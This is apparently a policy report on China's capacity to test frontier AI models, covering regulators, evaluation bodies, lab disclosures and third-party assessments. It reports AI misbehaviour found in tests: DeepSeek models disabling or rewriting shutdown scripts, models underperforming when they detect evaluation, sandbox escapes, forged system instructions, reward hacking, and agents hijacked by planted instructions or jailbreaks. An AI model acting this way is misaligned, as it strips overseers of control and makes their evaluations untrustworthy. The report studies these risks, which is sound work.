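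The best evidence that the state would intervene little in a release is that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 came out without any visible close scrutiny. But labs talk to regulators regularly and would have good reason to warn them about a much stronger model. ChinaTalk's summary of the podcast calls releasing such a model without notice "very bold and self-destructive behavior". Still, a warning would only be as good as the lab's own tests, and one of the staff points out that the people with enough expertise to brief the government have a stake in the AI race themselves.

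### What has changed since July

The plans to control foreign access are the most advanced. They include the draft export rules and the registration duty that began in October. In July, the CAC published a draft revision of its general rules for internet services. According to 聯合新聞網, the draft's AI clauses would require lawful training data that fits "socialist core values" and labels on AI-generated content. By late August, the outlet had found no announcement that the draft had been adopted.

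China is doing more to regulate AI agents, which carry out tasks with less supervision than a chatbot. In May, the CAC and two other bodies issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk and requires developers to get better at detecting and stopping improper behaviour. China has also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The standard could matter more for Heron than the current filing does, especially if it includes tests of what an agent can do.

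The CAC is aware of the danger. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official in its cybersecurity bureau, named frontier models' ability to find vulnerabilities as one of the main security risks and mentioned models that had escaped from test environments, according to Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*. In November an NDRC official said the agency was speeding up new safety standards for developers, Ding and Anderson reported. But none of these published measures adds a cyber test to the filing.

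Z.ai's two-week delay in publishing GLM-5.3's weights is the closest thing to a staged release so far. Before publishing them, the company also warned organisations about flaws in their systems. This resembles what Sheehan and Xu predicted, but on a much smaller scale and apparently with the lab in charge. It isn't publicly known whether the CAC or any other agency asked for the delay.

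## Which Chinese bodies can test for dangerous capabilities

If the CAC added a serious hacking test to its filing, someone would have to run it. Two state-linked institutions have published work that comes close to such a test: Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. Neither can order a lab to hand over a model or to delay a release. The ministries with those powers also have testing centres with long cybersecurity experience, but it isn't publicly known whether those centres have tested a frontier model.

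| Body | Parent or backer | Known AI safety work | Known access to models | Power over labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CnAISDA | Coalition with government backing | No tests of its own | None of its own | None |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed laboratory | Tests for hacking, weapons, deception and self-replication | Public models | None |
| CAICT | MIIT | Tests of content, coding models and agents | Models that companies register | None of its own |
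| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Chinese Academy of Sciences or Beijing city, depending on the account | Audit tool for AI agents | Unknown | None |
| CNCERT, the national cyber emergency team | CAC | Warnings about agent software | Unknown | Through the CAC |
| Third Research Institute | MPS | Seat on the AI standards group | Unknown | Through the police |
| China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center | MSS | Seat on the AI standards group | Unknown | Through state security |

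CnAISDA had no dedicated staff or budget in 2025. There are no reliable public figures for what the other bodies spend on testing AI or how many people do it.

### Why CnAISDA is a network

China launched CnAISDA alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025 as a shared name for existing institutions, whereas Britain and the United States each created a new government organisation to study AI safety. CnAISDA's members include Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, two institutes with ties to Tsinghua University, and two think tanks under MIIT, CAICT and CCID. Its Chinese name uses the word "network" and puts "development" before "safety".

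*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents to explain why China chose a network over a single agency. Several institutions had a claim to lead on AI safety, and a single agency would have forced the government to choose one of them. A network let the Party postpone that choice and avoid new safety requirements that might slow Chinese developers.

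A network was also enough for CnAISDA's main job of representing China abroad. That job requires well-known people more than test engineers, and CnAISDA has several: Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science; and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council.

In 2024 a Party plenum called for an "AI safety supervision system", which led some observers to expect a body that would test models domestically. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* concludes that China has so far built a platform for talking to foreigners instead. An NDRC official has confirmed that the government backs CnAISDA, but its formal relationship to the state is unclear.

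CnAISDA's best-documented activity since its launch was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. It hosted panels on subjects such as the risks from AI agents and how countries could verify an agreement. It also reissued voluntary safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies had signed the previous December, and the new version put slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. DeepSeek had signed the first version but was missing from the second. In 2026, Asia Society still found that the network itself tests no models, although several of its members do.

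### Shanghai AI Laboratory's study of about 20 models

Shanghai AI Laboratory is the most thorough of those members. In July 2025 it published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore. An accompanying study of roughly 100 pages applied the framework to about 20 Chinese and Western models, according to Import AI, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

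The framework sets two thresholds for each risk, a yellow line and a red line. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, and its developer can release it with routine monitoring. If a model is above the yellow line, the developer should add safeguards and control who can use it. If it is above the red line, the developer should suspend development or release.

The researchers tested seven areas, including collusion between AI agents, and no model crossed a red line in any of them. Every model also stayed below the yellow line for hacking and uncontrolled AI research. Most stayed below it for self-replication and strategic deception, but some reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) crossed it. Most models crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the researchers couldn't rule out that most had also crossed it in biology and chemistry.

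Clark thought these findings were similar to those of Western researchers. The methods were also similar, since the laboratory used Inspect, UK AISI's free evaluation software. A foreign institute could therefore repeat much of the work.

The study's reassuring result on hacking is out of date, because Kimi K3 completed a cyber range a year later. In February 2026 the laboratory published version 1.5, which covered five of the original areas and included harder hacking scenarios, but it also predates Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

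All the models in the first study were already public, so it doesn't show that any lab gave the researchers early access. The laboratory could test Heron in August, after its developer had published the weights, but it would have no way of knowing about the browser attack in March. The laboratory also trains its own general-purpose models, so a commercial lab might hesitate to give it unreleased weights that it could learn from.

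### CAICT's tests and certificates

CAICT has closer ties to the companies. It works with an industry alliance to recruit them for its AI Safety Benchmark, which began in April 2024 with tests of content, resistance to manipulation and safety in applications.

Version 2.0 of the benchmark, from February 2026, adds a category for frontier risks. According to AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, this category covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. But CAICT's testing plans for the first half of 2026 included only some of the benchmark's new categories. CAICT's first-quarter results covered agents that run on phones and other devices. These agents seldom produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe tasks.

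According to ChinAI, a newsletter by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, companies register their models for the main 2026 round, CAICT tests them in June and July, and it then issues certificates and publicises the results. CAICT plans to test, among other things, the safety of coding models and how far AI can write code by itself. The announcement doesn't require companies to submit a model before release. A company could volunteer one, but a lab worried about its new model would have good reason not to.

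CAICT's most detailed results come from July 2025, when it assessed 15 coding models from Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". All three companies publish weights, so CAICT may not have needed their help.

Most of CAICT's published results are anonymous, which makes it easier to recruit companies but means customers can't avoid the worst models. CAICT itself knows which models did badly and could tell MIIT. It isn't publicly known whether the ministry has ever acted on such a result.

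Later in 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank, almost certainly CAICT, found that most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to an earlier issue of *AI Safety in China*. Testing safeguards shows whether a model will help an attacker, but not how useful the help would be. The think tank also ranked loss of control over artificial general intelligence as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

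CAICT has also tested newer models for content risks, an older concern. In a joint test with Ant, it found that 6% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, and described this as a new type of content risk.

### The security ministries' testing centres

The China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center examines computer products for security flaws and runs a national vulnerability database. Outside researchers have long identified it as part of the MSS. The Third Research Institute does technical work for the police, including product testing. CNCERT monitors attacks on Chinese networks and runs its own vulnerability database.

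These bodies are probably better placed than Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT to judge whether an exploit written by a model would work against a real target. They may also see useful evidence early, because Z.ai says GLM-5.3's future findings will appear in state vulnerability databases, though it isn't clear which.

The evaluation centre has already shown how a tester can gain power. In December 2023 it published a list of processors and operating systems it considered secure and reliable, and new purchasing rules steered government offices towards products on the list. A similar list for AI would give labs a strong reason to let the centre test their models, at least those they hoped to sell to the government.

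So far, these agencies' known public work on AI has mostly been about protecting the software around a model. OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI agent operate a computer, spread quickly in China in early 2026. MIIT issued a warning about it through its vulnerability database on 5 February. In mid-March CNCERT described how instructions hidden in a web page could make an agent leak data, and a week later the MSS published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" for users. This advice helps people protect their agents from attackers. The agencies would need a different kind of test to measure how much damage an agent could do if it were used to attack others.

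### The standards group under Zhou Bowen

Several of these institutions now meet in one place. On 20 March 2026 TC260 set up an AI Safety Working Group, known as WG9, to take over work that it had previously combined with other subjects such as quantum computing. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs the group. It has four vice-chairs:

- Zhang Zhen of CNCERT
- Wei Kai of CAICT
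- Sheng Xiaobao of the police ministry's Third Research Institute
- Hou Yuanwei of the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center.

The CAC, MIIT, the police and state security are therefore all represented through their technical bodies. At the first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called on members to anticipate frontier risks and explore whether countries could recognise one another's evaluation results. Mutual recognition would require other countries to trust China's results, which is unlikely if the scores are anonymous.

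WG9 writes standards and has no published mandate to test models. TC260's priorities for 2026 include agent safety, guardrails, personal data and chatbots that imitate people. Agent safety is the closest of these to a dangerous-capability evaluation, but the priorities don't include measuring a model's ability to hack or to help make weapons. If WG9 wrote a standard for measuring these abilities, labs would have a common test for the first time, and the CAC could use it in the filing as it already uses the content standard.

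### AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

TC260 sets out its broader view of the dangers in its AI Safety Governance Framework. Officials presented the third edition on 14 September 2026 at the opening of China Cybersecurity Week in Jinan, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) sets out five principles, one of which is that AI must always remain under human control. The preface warns that models are beginning to improve themselves, and that people could become unable to predict or control the speed and direction of progress. The framework also proposes work on shared rules for catastrophic risks.

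The framework's treatment of deception matters most for testing. It warns that a model pursuing a goal may take permissions or outside resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive evaluators and hide what it can do. It cites industry reports of a model that disabled a shutdown script, models that deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested, and models that broke out of the test environment into real systems while trying to raise their scores.

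TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes evaluations less reliable. Suppose Heron can exploit 20 of the 41 browser flaws in ExploitBench but exploits only five when it recognises the test. An inspector who saw only the lower score would badly underestimate Heron's ability. Access to the weights or the lab's internal records would give the inspector a better chance of noticing the difference, but the CAC's test accounts provide neither.

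The drafters expect people with little skill to carry out complex cyberattacks by instructing a model in ordinary language. They also describe agents that start an attack on their own while pursuing a legitimate task. The 2025 edition had already covered misuse for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In the new edition, the drafters criticise closed releases because outsiders struggle to audit the safeguards, and open releases because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't repair every copy.

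None of this is binding on labs. TC260 writes standards but can't punish anyone. A foreign ministry spokesman described the new edition as a set of recommendations, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). Carnegie Endowment (2025) made the same point about the second edition, but noted that it could preview later standards and perhaps regulations. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the annual updates as a way for the CAC to keep its influence without rushing out new binding rules.

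A warning in the framework becomes a duty only after TC260 turns it into a standard and a regulator begins to enforce it, which takes time. In January 2025, TC260 published a plan for standards based on the first edition of the framework. By April 2026 it had not updated the plan for the second edition, and the third edition came out five months later.

The method for grading risks could also underrate the models that matter most here, which are capable but unreleased. TC260 recommends grading a system by factors that include how intelligent it is, where people use it and how widely. Before its release, Heron would score high on intelligence but probably low on how widely it was used, because only the lab's own staff were using it.

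### The warnings of September 2026

The framework came out during a month of unusually direct official warnings. According to Global Times, the CAC's Wang Lihong warned on 1 September about hacking, escapes from test environments, and AI lowering the barriers to ethically risky work in biology and genetics. He also accused some countries of producing misleading test reports to discredit foreign models. A regulator with that view will probably discount CAISI's findings about Chinese models, which makes it more important for China to have credible tests of its own.

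In an essay published on 13 September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six main risks from AI, including a threat to the security of China's political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). The Standard reported that he also warned that American models such as Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. His ministry therefore has a strong reason to learn how to measure models' hacking ability, though it may be more interested in American models than in Chinese ones.

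Zeng Yi, the director of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, published an article on 30 September in Study Times, a Central Party School newspaper for officials. He argued that no one should develop or deploy superintelligent AI until they can guarantee control over it. He compared the possible catastrophe to Chernobyl and urged officials to act before a crisis. He also wanted people to stay involved whenever AI improves itself, and countries to agree on red lines. Colville expects many of these ideas to be new to the officials who read them, and points out that they conflict with Z.ai's Tang Jie's stated goal of superintelligence.

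Zeng wants scientific confirmation that a system is safe before anyone deploys it. China has not decided which institution would provide that confirmation.

### The expertise-authority gap

Asia Society describes a split between the bodies that can test models and the bodies that have power over the labs, which fits the institutions above fairly well. If Shanghai AI Laboratory discovered Heron's browser attack in August, it could publish the result or warn an official, but it couldn't make the lab do anything. The CAC could order Heron's app offline, but its published tests probably wouldn't reveal the attack.

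Asia Society also finds that the technical institutions lack the links to biosecurity, cybersecurity and police bodies needed to test models under classified conditions. This especially limits testing in biology, where a tester has to know whether a dangerous answer is correct. CnAISDA seems to have good relations with the leading labs, but its experts do not appear to work inside them as CAISI's evaluators do in the United States.

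Some Chinese scholars see similar problems. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, of Tongji University's law school, argue that China has no adequate way to assess the risks of open models, and they propose a permanent centre where regulators, companies and safety experts would assess them. Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, says the rules for frontier AI do not require regular adversarial testing and rely mainly on researchers to behave ethically and report to the government in time.

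The gap is narrowest for hacking, because the security ministries have both legal power and experts in the subject. They may need only the model and a decision to test it. Asia Society based its judgement on public evidence, but these ministries are the bodies most likely to keep such work secret.

### Whether Beijing could close the gap quickly

China's centralised state might not need to close the gap in advance. If Party leaders became alarmed about a model, they could order the lab to hand it over and tell Shanghai AI Laboratory and the security ministries to test it together. The intelligence and data laws already give the state the power to do this, and the people involved have met through WG9. China also has expertise outside the state, in private groups such as Concordia AI and Fangcun that test released models.

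Some evidence suggests that information can reach China's top leaders quickly. Cai Qi, in effect Xi's chief of staff, helps oversee the CAC through a Party commission, and Asia Society expects the CAC's threat assessments to reach the leadership rapidly. Zheng Nanning, an AI scientist who briefed the Politburo in April 2025, warned three months later that self-improving AI could escape control, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. In July 2026, Xi referred to loss of control over AI. DigiChina's *Forum* identifies this as his first known mention of the risk, but its contributor doubts that China's leaders use the term the way safety researchers do.

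Chinese agencies responded quickly to OpenClaw. Within about six weeks, three parts of the state had issued warnings, and TC260 followed with a draft guide. But each agency acted on its own, and OpenClaw was a public program that anyone could examine, so they had much more to react to than they would with a secret model.

Divided authority would also slow testing. According to Asia Society, Xi has deliberately balanced responsibility for AI among senior leaders instead of putting one of them in charge of all of it. An order from the top leadership could override this division in an emergency, but routine testing needs a body with ongoing responsibility for it.

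Another obstacle is that regulators and labs have other priorities. At the July 2026 World AI Conference, contacts close to the regulators said that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026). The contacts described little attention to weapons misuse, and loss of control was largely absent from the labs' priorities. Several people argued that American chip restrictions leave labs with less computing power for safety tests. They have an interest in saying so, but testing an agent thoroughly does take a lot of computing power.

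Within weeks, Beijing could probably bring together the expertise and authority needed to test a single model that had already alarmed officials, especially if the danger was hacking. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in about a week, but they already had the staff, cyber ranges and comparison scores. A Chinese team that had to assemble these first would need longer, and longer still to test for biological dangers.

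Knowing when to give the order is harder. For an unreleased model like Heron, leaders would have to learn of the danger from the lab, an informant or an accident, because no Chinese body is known to test such models routinely. Asia Society hopes that talks with the United States will push China to concentrate its testing in a few stronger institutions, since American officials would need a counterpart that can both evaluate a model and act on the result.

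## What Chinese labs publish and what outside tests have found

No Chinese agency is known to test unreleased models routinely, so most public knowledge of a model's dangers comes from the lab that made it or from people who test it after release. The labs publish little, although a few disclosed much more in 2026 than before. Outside testers have repeatedly found that users can get past the models' safeguards.

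### How often labs publish a safety result

The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and the five independent developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found a published safety result that it could match to the specific model for 31 (3.6%), according to The Indian Express. Only nine (1.1%) had such a result by the day of launch. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models.

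SemiAnalysis counted a result only if the company gave specific findings for a named model on harmful output, toxicity, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities or resistance to jailbreaks (requests designed to get past a model's refusals). It did not count general statements that the company had trained the model to be safe. But a toxicity score for a small chatbot counted as much as a full set of hacking tests, so companies have probably published dangerous-capability results for well under 31 models.

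The percentages are a poor guide to the strongest models. The nine companies averaged 95 releases each, and many of these must be small or specialised models that few people would expect to come with a weapons test. More seriously, SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control.

The labs may have run these tests without publishing the results. To complete the CAC's filing, a lab has to check well over a thousand of its model's answers, and hardly any of those results are public. But the filing is mostly about content, and SemiAnalysis points out that China's binding rules don't require developers to assess risks from a model's capabilities. A lab that publishes nothing about hacking may therefore not have tested for it.

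The review has no figures for American companies, so it can't show that Chinese labs disclose less than American ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major models, but a count of every American release since 2021 would also include many minor models.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) compares companies across countries. Its reviewers gave failing grades to three companies: xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in Europe. Anthropic got the highest grade, partly for its relatively strong transparency. A company that tests carefully but publishes nothing would probably do badly on such an index, so DeepSeek's grade partly reflects how little it had disclosed.

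DeepSeek had disclosed very little at the end of 2025. The document that accompanied its V3.2 model that December did not mention safety evaluations, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. Transformer thought V3.2 was probably too weak to be dangerous, but objected that outsiders could not tell whether DeepSeek had checked.

### The commitments of December 2024

DeepSeek had promised more than this a year earlier, when it and 16 other Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The companies undertook to do three things:

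- look for severe threats through red-teaming, which means attacking their own models as an adversary would
- be open about what their frontier models can and can't do
- set up internal structures responsible for the security of these models.

The text is very similar to the commitments that AI companies from several countries made at a 2024 summit in Seoul (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

SemiAnalysis's percentages are an unfair test of these promises because they include almost four years of releases from before anyone had signed. The lack of any frontier model with tests in all three areas is better evidence, since the review continued for 21 months after the signing. By that measure, the companies had done little to keep the second promise. In 2025, AI Frontiers similarly found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, and that compliance was patchy in the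 rest of the world too.

DeepSeek was not among the signatories when CnAISDA reissued the Chinese commitments in July 2025, but it has since published more about its models' misbehaviour than any of its Chinese rivals. Signing has therefore been a weak guide to what a lab discloses. According to AI Safety in China, thirteen Chinese companies have also signed separate commitments on the safety of AI agents that an industry alliance organised.

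Four American labs, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had said they would pause development if their systems approached certain danger thresholds. The reviewers for the safety index found that all four had weakened or dropped these commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). In both the United States and China, a lab that breaks a voluntary promise risks little more than criticism.

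### Misbehaviour described in technical papers

Labs often publish a technical paper with a new model, and some of these papers describe what went wrong in training. Many of the problems come from reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task without doing it as intended. For example, a coding agent might look up the answer on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Alibaba's Qwen team concluded in June 2026 that reward hacking is an inevitable result of training a model for long enough against an imperfect measure of success.

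Colville compared what the Chinese labs admitted in 2026.

| Lab | What it disclosed | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | A model reached GitHub by another route after being denied access, tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems | No major gap identified |
| Z.ai and Xiaomi | Agents used the network access they had to look for answers outside the test | No major gap identified |
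| Moonshot | Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its systems during early testing | Whether the model left its sandbox to find answers |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8 tried to leave its sandbox during tests | Whether any attempt succeeded |
| MiniMax | Reward hacking in mathematical proofs and realistic chatbots | Whether the same thing happened with sandboxes |

Alibaba's disclosure comes from a comparison of Qwen3.8 with models from Z.ai, OpenAI and Anthropic. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 tried to leave the sandbox most often. Alibaba competes with Z.ai, so it had a reason to welcome that result, but it also reported its own model's attempts.

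Moonshot's omission is easier to judge because an outsider has tested the same model. In August the American start-up Frontier Security ran Kimi K3 in a misconfigured sandbox that let it reach a short list of websites, and it went straight to GitHub. Moonshot may never have seen this behaviour in training, but that would be surprising, since the lab was already struggling to control the agent.

None of the labs has reported a model breaking out of a properly secured sandbox or attacking another company's systems, and no outside tester has found evidence that one did. This is mildly reassuring, but ranking the labs by how few incidents they have admitted would put DeepSeek last and MiniMax near the top simply because MiniMax has said less.

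Labs also publish their papers late. If Heron's developer were as candid as DeepSeek, it might describe the stolen password in the paper it published with the model in July, three months after the incident. A less candid lab could leave the incident out, since no rule requires these papers to cover incidents. Colville says many Chinese labs have no whistleblower policy, so an engineer who objected to the omission would have no clear way to report it.

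### Precautions before release

Graylin and colleagues report that foreign visitors to the 2026 World AI Conference found Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as a matter of following rules rather than as a research priority. Several labs have still taken precautions that no published rule required.

Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks and publicly cited safety as the reason. A researcher at Concordia AI said they knew of no Chinese lab that had done this before, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks.

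Only the training is part of the weights. Someone who downloads GLM-5.3 can run it without the screening or the monitoring, so those protections mainly cover people who use Z.ai's own service. The training did poorly in Fasano and colleagues' simulated tests, where simple techniques usually worked on GLM-5.3 but failed against Anthropic's Claude models with their safeguards on. The tests compared an open model with closed ones that their developer can surround with extra protection, and Anthropic was testing its own product. Even so, the delay probably did more good by giving defenders time to fix their systems than by making the model safe to release.

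Moonshot tried to limit what Kimi K3.1 Pro learned in the first place by removing material about cyberattacks from its training, a step that AI Safety in China covered in October. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the improvement. A model that gets much better at programming will also get better at hacking, even if it has read less about attacks. For an open model, removing the material still has an advantage over training the model to refuse, because a malicious user has to teach the model what it is missing, which is usually harder than getting it to stop refusing.

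Tencent had the safety firms Alice and Fangcun AI test Hy4 before its release in November 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*. In September, Z.ai had worked with Concordia AI on the risks of Z.ai's open-weight models. Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación* describes this kind of outside review as increasingly common among Chinese labs. Tencent's arrangement is the more important because the testing came before release. The published accounts don't describe how deeply the two firms could examine Hy4 or whether they could have delayed its release.

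In August 2026 ByteDance reportedly created a department for AI data and safety at the same level as Douyin and Seed, its model research team. The department's head, Wang Yinglei, used to oversee platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. The department grew out of a data team from 2023, and most of its known tasks are still about data, such as finding, cleaning and artificially generating it and checking its quality, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026). None of these tasks is a dangerous-capability evaluation. Colville has since reported that ByteDance is expanding its safety testing, so the department's work may be changing.

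### What open weights let outsiders test

Outsiders can test a model without the lab's permission if the lab publishes its weights. In 2025 CAISI tested three DeepSeek models on its own computers instead of through DeepSeek's service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*. This let CAISI separate the models' own behaviour from the effects of filters on DeepSeek's website. The models still repeated some misleading Chinese government narratives, so that tendency came from training.

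Published weights let outsiders examine only the version of a model that the lab chose to release. Moonshot's figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro suggest that the company had, or could have built, a version that scored 90.5% on the hacking test, but outsiders can download only the one that scored 81%. They also can't see how people inside the lab use a model, or what it did before the lab finished training it.

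The labs disclose little about their training data. DeepSeek has said that it collected web pages for its V3 model and that some of them contained answers written by OpenAI's models. But Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* found that DeepSeek did not clearly distinguish the data it gathered itself from existing public collections. A tester who wanted to know whether a model was trained on dangerous biology papers would have to infer it from the model's answers.

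### DeepSeek's models and the order to shut down

Two Chinese groups tested DeepSeek's models in the autumn of 2026, and both examined whether the models would let someone switch them off. An AI agent working on a long task may have access to the software that controls its own shutdown. If it disables that software to finish the job, its operators lose one of their simplest means of control.

Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to test whether it would exceed a user's instructions, evade human oversight or improperly influence people. After a warning that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The figure fell to 2% when it was explicitly told to allow the shutdown, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*.

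The difference suggests that the model will usually accept a shutdown when given the extra instruction, but does not reliably do so by default. If a company's agents received 10,000 such warnings and behaved as they did in the tests, they would disable the software about 3,900 times without the instruction and 200 times with it. Adding the instruction is easy, but many users won't know they need it. V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter in the week after its release.

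In another test, V4.1 Flash stopped a different agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere. It did better than earlier V4 models in several scenarios, including blackmail and access to dangerous tools. Li Xiaojian, Fangcun's chief executive, told Global Times, a state-run newspaper, that the aim was to highlight problems common to large models, not to single out DeepSeek.

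Fangcun took no money, free computing power or special access from DeepSeek. It used the public API between 4 and 25 October. DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash on 17 October, so Fangcun had about eight days to test it and probably spent much of the first two weeks on the older models it used for comparison.

Concordia AI ran the second test, and DeepSeek paid for it. The *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compares the August version of V4 Pro with the April version, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. V4 Pro rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails (extra safeguards added around the model) and in 12% with them.

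Fangcun and Concordia AI tested different models, and Fangcun added an instruction while Concordia AI added guardrails. The similar figures of 39% and 40% therefore don't confirm each other. The results do support the more limited conclusion that two recent DeepSeek models sometimes resist shutdown and that fairly simple measures make this much less common.

Both groups also warned that the models often seemed to know they were being tested, which could skew the results in either direction. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or it might treat the warning as a puzzle and look for a way round it. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai found the same awareness in some leading Chinese and Western models, including Meta's, according to dnoticias.pt's *Modelo de inteligência artificial da DeepSeek resistiu a tentativas de desativação* (2026). The percentages are therefore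 useful for comparing test conditions but unreliable as forecasts of how often an agent would resist shutdown in real use.

### Concordia AI's other findings

The assessment of V4 Pro covered cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In all five areas, V4 Pro was less capable of doing harm than both the best closed models and the best open ones.

V4 Pro could help a user find and exploit software flaws, but it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat the human baseline scores on some biology benchmarks, and Concordia AI thought it might help people solve laboratory problems or interpret DNA and protein sequences. It showed only a limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for a long time.

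The safeguards were the weaker part. When attackers adapted their jailbreaks to V4 Pro, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the risk. Adding guardrails raised its scores under attack by 18 to 47 points, most in biology. A company that offers the model as a service can install these guardrails, but someone with a private copy can leave them out. Concordia AI therefore warns that a model with weaker dangerous abilities is not necessarily less risky to release.

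DeepSeek agreed not to review, revise or veto the findings, and the two sides fixed the fee in advance. These are good arrangements, but they don't remove a consultancy's incentive to stay on good terms with companies that might hire it again. Still, the published results include several that are unfavorable to DeepSeek. Concordia AI also searched the test logs for cheating and found that the model sometimes looked up answers or exploited weaknesses in the test environment.

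The assessment fills the gap that SemiAnalysis found, because it covers hacking, biology and loss of control in a single frontier model. But it came out on 26 November, more than three months after the version it tested was released. Concordia AI also tested the model only through an API and, judging by its description of its methods, did not examine DeepSeek's internal records.

Concordia AI also runs a risk monitor, which applies the same kinds of tests to many models over time. One-off tests can't show a trend, and companies' own assessments are hard to compare because each company chooses its own methods. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the first version tracked models from 15 developers around the world, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. It calculated a risk index for each of four areas: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. All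 four indices rose sharply over the first year it covered.

Later updates, listed in AI Safety in China, are more mixed. In the first quarter of 2026, safeguards against misuse improved while safety against loss of control stagnated. A second version of the monitor came out on 19 July, and by August Concordia AI was reporting that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of that increase may come from changes to the monitor. The monitor also includes Western models, so its overall trend does not reflect Chinese labs alone.

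### American and British tests

CAISI has been testing Chinese models since 2025. Its first published evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

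The announcement was openly political. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used it to declare that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. A Chinese official could dismiss CAISI's numbers for this reason, but there is now also evidence from outside the American government that jailbreaks defeat DeepSeek's safeguards. Concordia AI later found a similar weakness in a newer DeepSeek model, in a test that DeepSeek had paid for, and the American research group FAR.AI called V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle.

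CAISI's estimates of how far China trails are more open to dispute. CAISI judged that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was the most capable Chinese model at the time but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. In spring 2026, it estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek had presented V4 Pro as roughly equal to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but CAISI found it closer to the older GPT-5, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. CAISI also thought the gap was widening, while an index by the private testing firm Artificial Analysis showed it staying fairly constant over the same period.

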